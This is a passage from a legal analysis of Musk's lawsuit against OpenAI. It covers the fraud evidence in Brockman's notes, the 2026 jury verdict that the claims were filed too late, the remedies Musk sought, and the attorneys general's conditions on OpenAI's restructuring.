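Musk's false advertising claim failed for a different reason. It relied on OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, but by his own account he had agreed to fund the project that June, and his exhibits showed that he had helped write the announcement. Gonzalez Rogers said he would need to identify misleading public statements that he had not helped write. He therefore could not use OpenAI's broadest public promise under this law, though her reasoning would not apply to a donor who gave money after reading the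 announcement.

### Brockman's notes and the fraud claim

Under California law, making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud. Musk therefore needed evidence of what Altman and Brockman intended when they reassured him in 2017. He got some from Brockman's personal files, which OpenAI had to hand over in the lawsuit.

In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After talking to Sutskever on 6 November, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". But he thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit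 from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him.

In the January order, the judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". They can also be read as showing that he was trying not to lie, since he was recording what he did not want to say to Musk. OpenAI also did not become a b-corp three months later; it announced its capped-profit company sixteen months later. Brockman wrote the November entries after the September assurances, so they are indirect evidence of what he meant by them. They are more damaging to the assurances he kept giving until January 2018, although by then he was promising only that OpenAI would do its best to stay a nonprofit. The notes are also evidence of Brockman's thinking, not Altman's.

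OpenAI also argued that Musk could not have been deceived, because he testified that he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017. The judge answered that suspicion did not amount to knowledge, since Altman and Brockman had kept reassuring him and he had kept giving millions of dollars. Whether he relied on them was therefore a question for trial.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). That overstates the ruling, since the judge had found only that the evidence could support such a conclusion. No jury decided whether it did. Musk dropped both fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). In a filing quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the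 World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), he said he wanted to keep the case focused on OpenAI's charitable mission. He had also stopped seeking compensation for himself, so he could no longer win punitive damages for fraud.

### How much the rulings decided

A claim survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff has "plausibly alleged something legally actionable", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), published after the May order. Summary judgment is a harder test because the plaintiff needs evidence, though the judge still views that evidence in the plaintiff's favor. The judge had decided some questions of law, including whether a settlor can sue, but had not found that Musk created a trust or that OpenAI breached one.

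Some commentators thought she had come close to doing so in March 2025. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely read the "toss-up" as being about Musk's standing, and argued that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the case against the conversion had merit. A former OpenAI employee told him that Musk's chance of winning was "definitely over 75%" if he had standing. On 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded two days after the order, the UCLA nonprofit law expert Rose Chan Loui also treated standing as the main hurdle and called the judge "very sympathetic" on the rest.

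The order does not support this reading very well. The judge found Musk's standing sufficient in footnote 11, but she called it a toss-up whether he could show that a contract or trust existed. Her most encouraging remarks for Musk depended on that question. She wrote that the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" toward the plaintiffs "if a trust was created", italicizing the "if". Without a trust there was nothing to breach, so a donor with undoubted standing could still have lost.

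Lovely and Chan Loui had some basis for their view. Musk's standing as a settlor assumes that he created a trust, so the two questions are hard to separate. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that Musk would have no standing if there was no trust. The judge also made one unconditional statement, agreeing that using "the public's money" to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". But she undercut Musk's own claim to such harm in a footnote about the $97.4 billion he and other investors had offered for OpenAI's assets that February.

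Chan Loui argued that OpenAI held its assets in charitable trust regardless of what Musk expected when he donated. In her view, the trust came from OpenAI's commitments to the public, starting with its certificate of incorporation. If so, the public's claim on those assets would not depend on Musk proving an agreement about his donations. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, was considering only the donor's position when she told Meyer that without a binding contract a donor "cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert".

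Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that the March order was "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it difficult for OpenAI to restructure quickly. The judge had offered to hold the trial in the fall of 2025, but it did not begin until April 2026, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring.

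## The 2026 verdict and who else can enforce the commitments

Musk lost because he had waited too long to sue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had rejected this argument from OpenAI in May 2025, when she had to take Musk's version of the facts as true, and in January 2026 she left it for the trial. On 18 May 2026 a jury agreed with OpenAI, and she dismissed the claims the same day. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one.

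### When Musk should have known

The time limit for suing starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has enough information that he should have discovered it. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge applied a three-year limit to fraud and a two-year limit to unjust enrichment. Musk sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024. Under the three-year limit, he was in time only if he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong before August 2021. Under the two-year limit, the date was August 2022.

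Musk was partly responsible for the shorter time limit. At the January hearing, he conceded that his unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement, not fraud. The concession helped him answer the objection that he was suing twice over the same conduct, but it also gave him one year less to sue.

OpenAI argued that Musk had known enough by 2017, when he suspected he was "being swindled", or by 2019 at the latest. By then he had received the August 2018 term sheet and the March 2019 draft announcement, and Microsoft's first investment had become public in July 2019.

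Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, so he could not have seen the full extent of the change until 2023. He called its public disclosures "bare bones" and its cap on investors' profits "illusory". He also pointed to Altman's March 2019 assurance that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge thought a jury could believe either account. This was only a small victory for Musk, because a defendant who wants to end a fraud claim on this ground before trial faces an "extremely difficult burden".

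Musk's own words from September 2020 were harder to explain. That month, when he also made his last payment, he responded publicly to reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This was eleven months before the earlier cutoff. Musk said openness was one of the two conditions he had put on his gifts, and he was already complaining that OpenAI no longer met it. He therefore had good reason to ask whether he had a claim, even if he had not seen the contracts.

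At trial, Musk said that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him, but that OpenAI "stole the charity" with the third, in 2023. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called that deal a "horse of a different color", according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. The distinction had some merit. The 2023 deal brought in $10 billion, gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology, and let it collect up to $60 billion, a ceiling that would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

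But dating the breach to 2023 weakened the rest of Musk's case. His best objection was that OpenAI had moved nearly everything of value out of the charity, which it began doing in 2019. If that transfer was the breach, he had to explain why he did not find out about it for years, even though he was a co-founder and had received the term sheet. Suing over the 2023 deal instead put him within the time limit, but he was then objecting to further rights granted by a business that already held the technology.

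OpenAI had a milder version of the same difficulty, since it was arguing that Musk had known for years about a breach it said never happened. But the two positions are compatible, because a defendant can deny wrongdoing and also argue that, if there was any, the plaintiff knew about it at the time.

### The claims and remedies at trial

Musk dropped his fraud claims in April 2026, leaving three claims for the jury. *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* (Chakraborty) gives the defendants and outcomes listed below, and the time limits come from Local News Matters. The cutoff for Microsoft is later because Musk did not sue it until November 2024.

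| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cutoff for Musk's knowledge | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | 3 years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC | 2 years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 | Not reached |

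Less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed what he was asking for. Although he was suing over the OpenAI nonprofit's charitable mission, the only remedy he had listed in January was for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, a large part of its wealth. His expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share and by the portion he attributed to Musk's contributions.

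On 7 April he asked instead for the money to go to the nonprofit. Fortune (2026) put the amount at up to $134 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove both Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the October 2025 restructuring. The request in the lawsuit that came closest to enforcing the mission itself was for an order making OpenAI honor its "original charter commitments" in any future product release, fundraising or corporate transaction, with the judge able to punish violations as contempt of court.

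OpenAI (2026) objected three days later that Musk was now claiming money on the nonprofit's behalf, although the judge had already ruled that he could not bring claims for it. It also complained, with some justification, that he had offered no way to measure what Altman or Brockman had gained. Among the OpenAI defendants, Wazzan had analyzed only the nonprofit. Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 one that Musk now wanted to undo.

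The objection left Musk with two difficult options, since money for himself would come from the charity he said he was protecting, and he might have no standing to claim money for the charity. Still, the April version suits a charitable trust claim better, because enforcing a trust is meant to return property to its purpose. *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 17 April the judge criticized both sides' "constantly shifting" positions and doubted that she had authority to grant what Musk wanted. She had planned to decide the remedies without the jury, but the verdict ended the remedies phase.

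### What the jurors heard, and what they did not

In January, Musk had relied on two conditions for his gifts, openness and nonprofit status. He now gave a broader account, saying he had given the money for the specific purpose of developing AI safely, on an open-source basis, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone.

Musk's lawyers supported this with messages from 2015, when Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. This is useful evidence because it connects the money to Musk's concern about how it would be used. But Musk was proposing to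 discuss governance, which falls short of stating terms.

The judge's instructions may not have helped Musk here. In January she had cited a gift to a hospital for medical research as specific enough to create a trust, but the example she gave the jury was a gift for research on a particular disease. "Safe, open AI for humanity" looks more like the general medical research example, and it also looks a lot like OpenAI's general mission.

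Most of Musk's evidence of a breach was about money. Brockman held a stake worth about $30 billion and Sutskever one worth $7 billion. Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that later made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, including the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit's share of the business was worth roughly $200 billion. That is a good answer to the charge that the founders had left the charity with nothing, but it does not settle whether the charity broke a condition on Musk's gifts.

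Safety was now part of the trust Musk alleged, but the jurors heard little about it. Each side accused the other of neglecting safety, and the judge repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence or arguing the point at length. She said a federal court might one day try a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about AI safety. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, could not tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction because the judge considered the word "extinction" prejudicial, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

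The judge's ruling on extinction was probably right, since the danger of AGI is not evidence of what Musk's money was for. Evidence of how OpenAI tested its models would have been more relevant to a promise of safe development. But Musk had built his case around the Microsoft deal and the insiders' equity, so the ruling probably did him little harm.

### The verdict

The verdict form had eight questions. Before deliberations, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the ones about lateness could cut the jury's work short. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that the trust and unjust enrichment claims were both too late. Under the form's instructions, they then skipped the remaining questions, including whether Musk had proved his claims and whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not decide the defenses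 that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants and that his own misconduct should prevent him from winning.

The jurors' answers do not show which event they thought should have alerted him. It may have been the 2019 announcement, the 2020 post, or both.

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said a brief written ruling would follow. She found "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Her agreement makes an appeal harder because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, although they do reconsider questions of law, such as which time limit applies.

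Whether a trust existed remained an open question from the March 2025 "toss-up" to the final verdict form, so supporters of either side could easily read too much into the result. Law360 reported that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching a trust, which is true only in the sense that Musk lost the claim. Musk went further in the other direction. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only remaining question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, though no judge or jury had found that they stole anything.

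### The appeal and the claims still open

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, and this case had many left. Molo said he expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner.

Most of Musk's remaining claims concerned competition law, including his challenge to the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects also remained. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to damage it with public attacks, litigation and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025).

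In July 2026 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, any counterclaims, and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment" (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). By 10 July Musk had also won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted he would get far, given the judge's skepticism. Trial witnesses had spent three weeks describing fierce competition in AI, and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought this testimony would make it harder to prove that anyone had suppressed competition.

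Even a complete win on those antitrust claims would do little for OpenAI's founding mission. Antitrust law protects competition, so a judge could find the company's dealings with Microsoft unlawful without considering whether they benefited humanity.

### Outsiders who tried to be heard

Several groups that were not parties to the case tried to influence it through friend-of-the-court briefs. These briefs let groups offer a judge information or arguments, but do not entitle them to call witnesses, seek a remedy or appeal.

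Encode, a youth group that works on AI policy, filed an amicus brief during the dispute over the preliminary injunction, and Microsoft filed an opposition to it, according to Law360's list of court documents. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file another through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In it, they said that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and they attacked Altman's integrity. The judge declined to accept the brief.

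Unlike Encode, the employees had seen how OpenAI used its mission inside the company, and they might have been able to say whether people took jobs there because of it. But their reliance on the mission would not have shown what conditions Musk put on his donations, and it gave them no claim of their own in his lawsuit.

### The attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, filed a friend-of-the-court brief telling the judge about her review of the restructuring. She had powers of her own, so she could act whether or not Musk won.

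California's attorney general did not support Musk either. Musk had named him as a defendant, and he responded with a motion to dismiss. In April 2025 he declined to join Musk's side, but this did not mean he was satisfied with OpenAI's plans, which he continued to examine for another six months.

In its April 2026 filing, OpenAI argued that Musk's proposed order would make a federal court manage a Delaware nonprofit indefinitely and would displace two attorneys general who had spent over a year reviewing the restructuring. The point about management is strong, because a judge who had to approve every product release would need some way to decide which releases served humanity, and Musk had not suggested one.

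The filing also shows that few people can remove a director who ignores the mission. OpenAI cited a California statute that gives this right only to another director, enough of the charity's members, or the attorney general. Under OpenAI's original bylaws, the directors were the members. If that is still true, only the directors and the attorney general have this right. OpenAI pointed out that California's attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited about removing charity directors.

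OpenAI also wrote that the nonprofit "remains subject" to the jurisdiction of the two attorneys general. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it had declined to discuss the scope of that office's authority. The later statement is a clearer acknowledgment, made when it was useful against Musk, and either attorney general could cite it in a future dispute.

### What the states obtained

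Musk had once treated the attorneys general's consent as decisive, asking the judge in the injunction dispute to stop OpenAI "absent such approval". OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both states had finished their reviews, and told the court that Musk had not tried to stop it. In March 2026 Molo said that the attorneys general's involvement had "nothing to do with the issues in the case", and a month later Musk was asking the judge to undo the transaction the states had reviewed.

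California's attorney general agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, which is narrower than OpenAI's claim that the two states "approved" it. That agreement is not a ruling that the 2019 transfer of employees and technology was lawful.

OpenAI says the negotiations changed the structure. The final version included provisions confirming that the nonprofit remained in control, and OpenAI agreed to continue engaging with both offices. The most important safety condition in California's agreement requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

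This commitment is firmer than anything Musk could point to in the founders' emails. It specifies the people it binds and the decisions it covers, and it rules out profit as a reason for releasing a model. But it does not define how safe a model has to be. A board could approve a risky release by arguing that OpenAI must stay at the forefront to fulfill its mission, much as OpenAI has argued about raising money. To show a breach, someone would need evidence of the directors' actual reasons.

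OpenAI accepted the conditions to satisfy the attorneys general, who are therefore the obvious people to enforce them. The judge's rulings don't give donors the right to enforce an agreement between OpenAI and a state. Her decision on Musk's standing concerned the terms of his own gifts, and a former employee or a ChatGPT user would have a weaker basis for standing than he did.

The nonprofit's board could act sooner than either state, since it controls the company and can replace the company's directors. But after the trial, Local News Matters reported that the two boards were identical except for one person. To overrule the company on safety, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would have to reverse a decision they had made as directors of the company.
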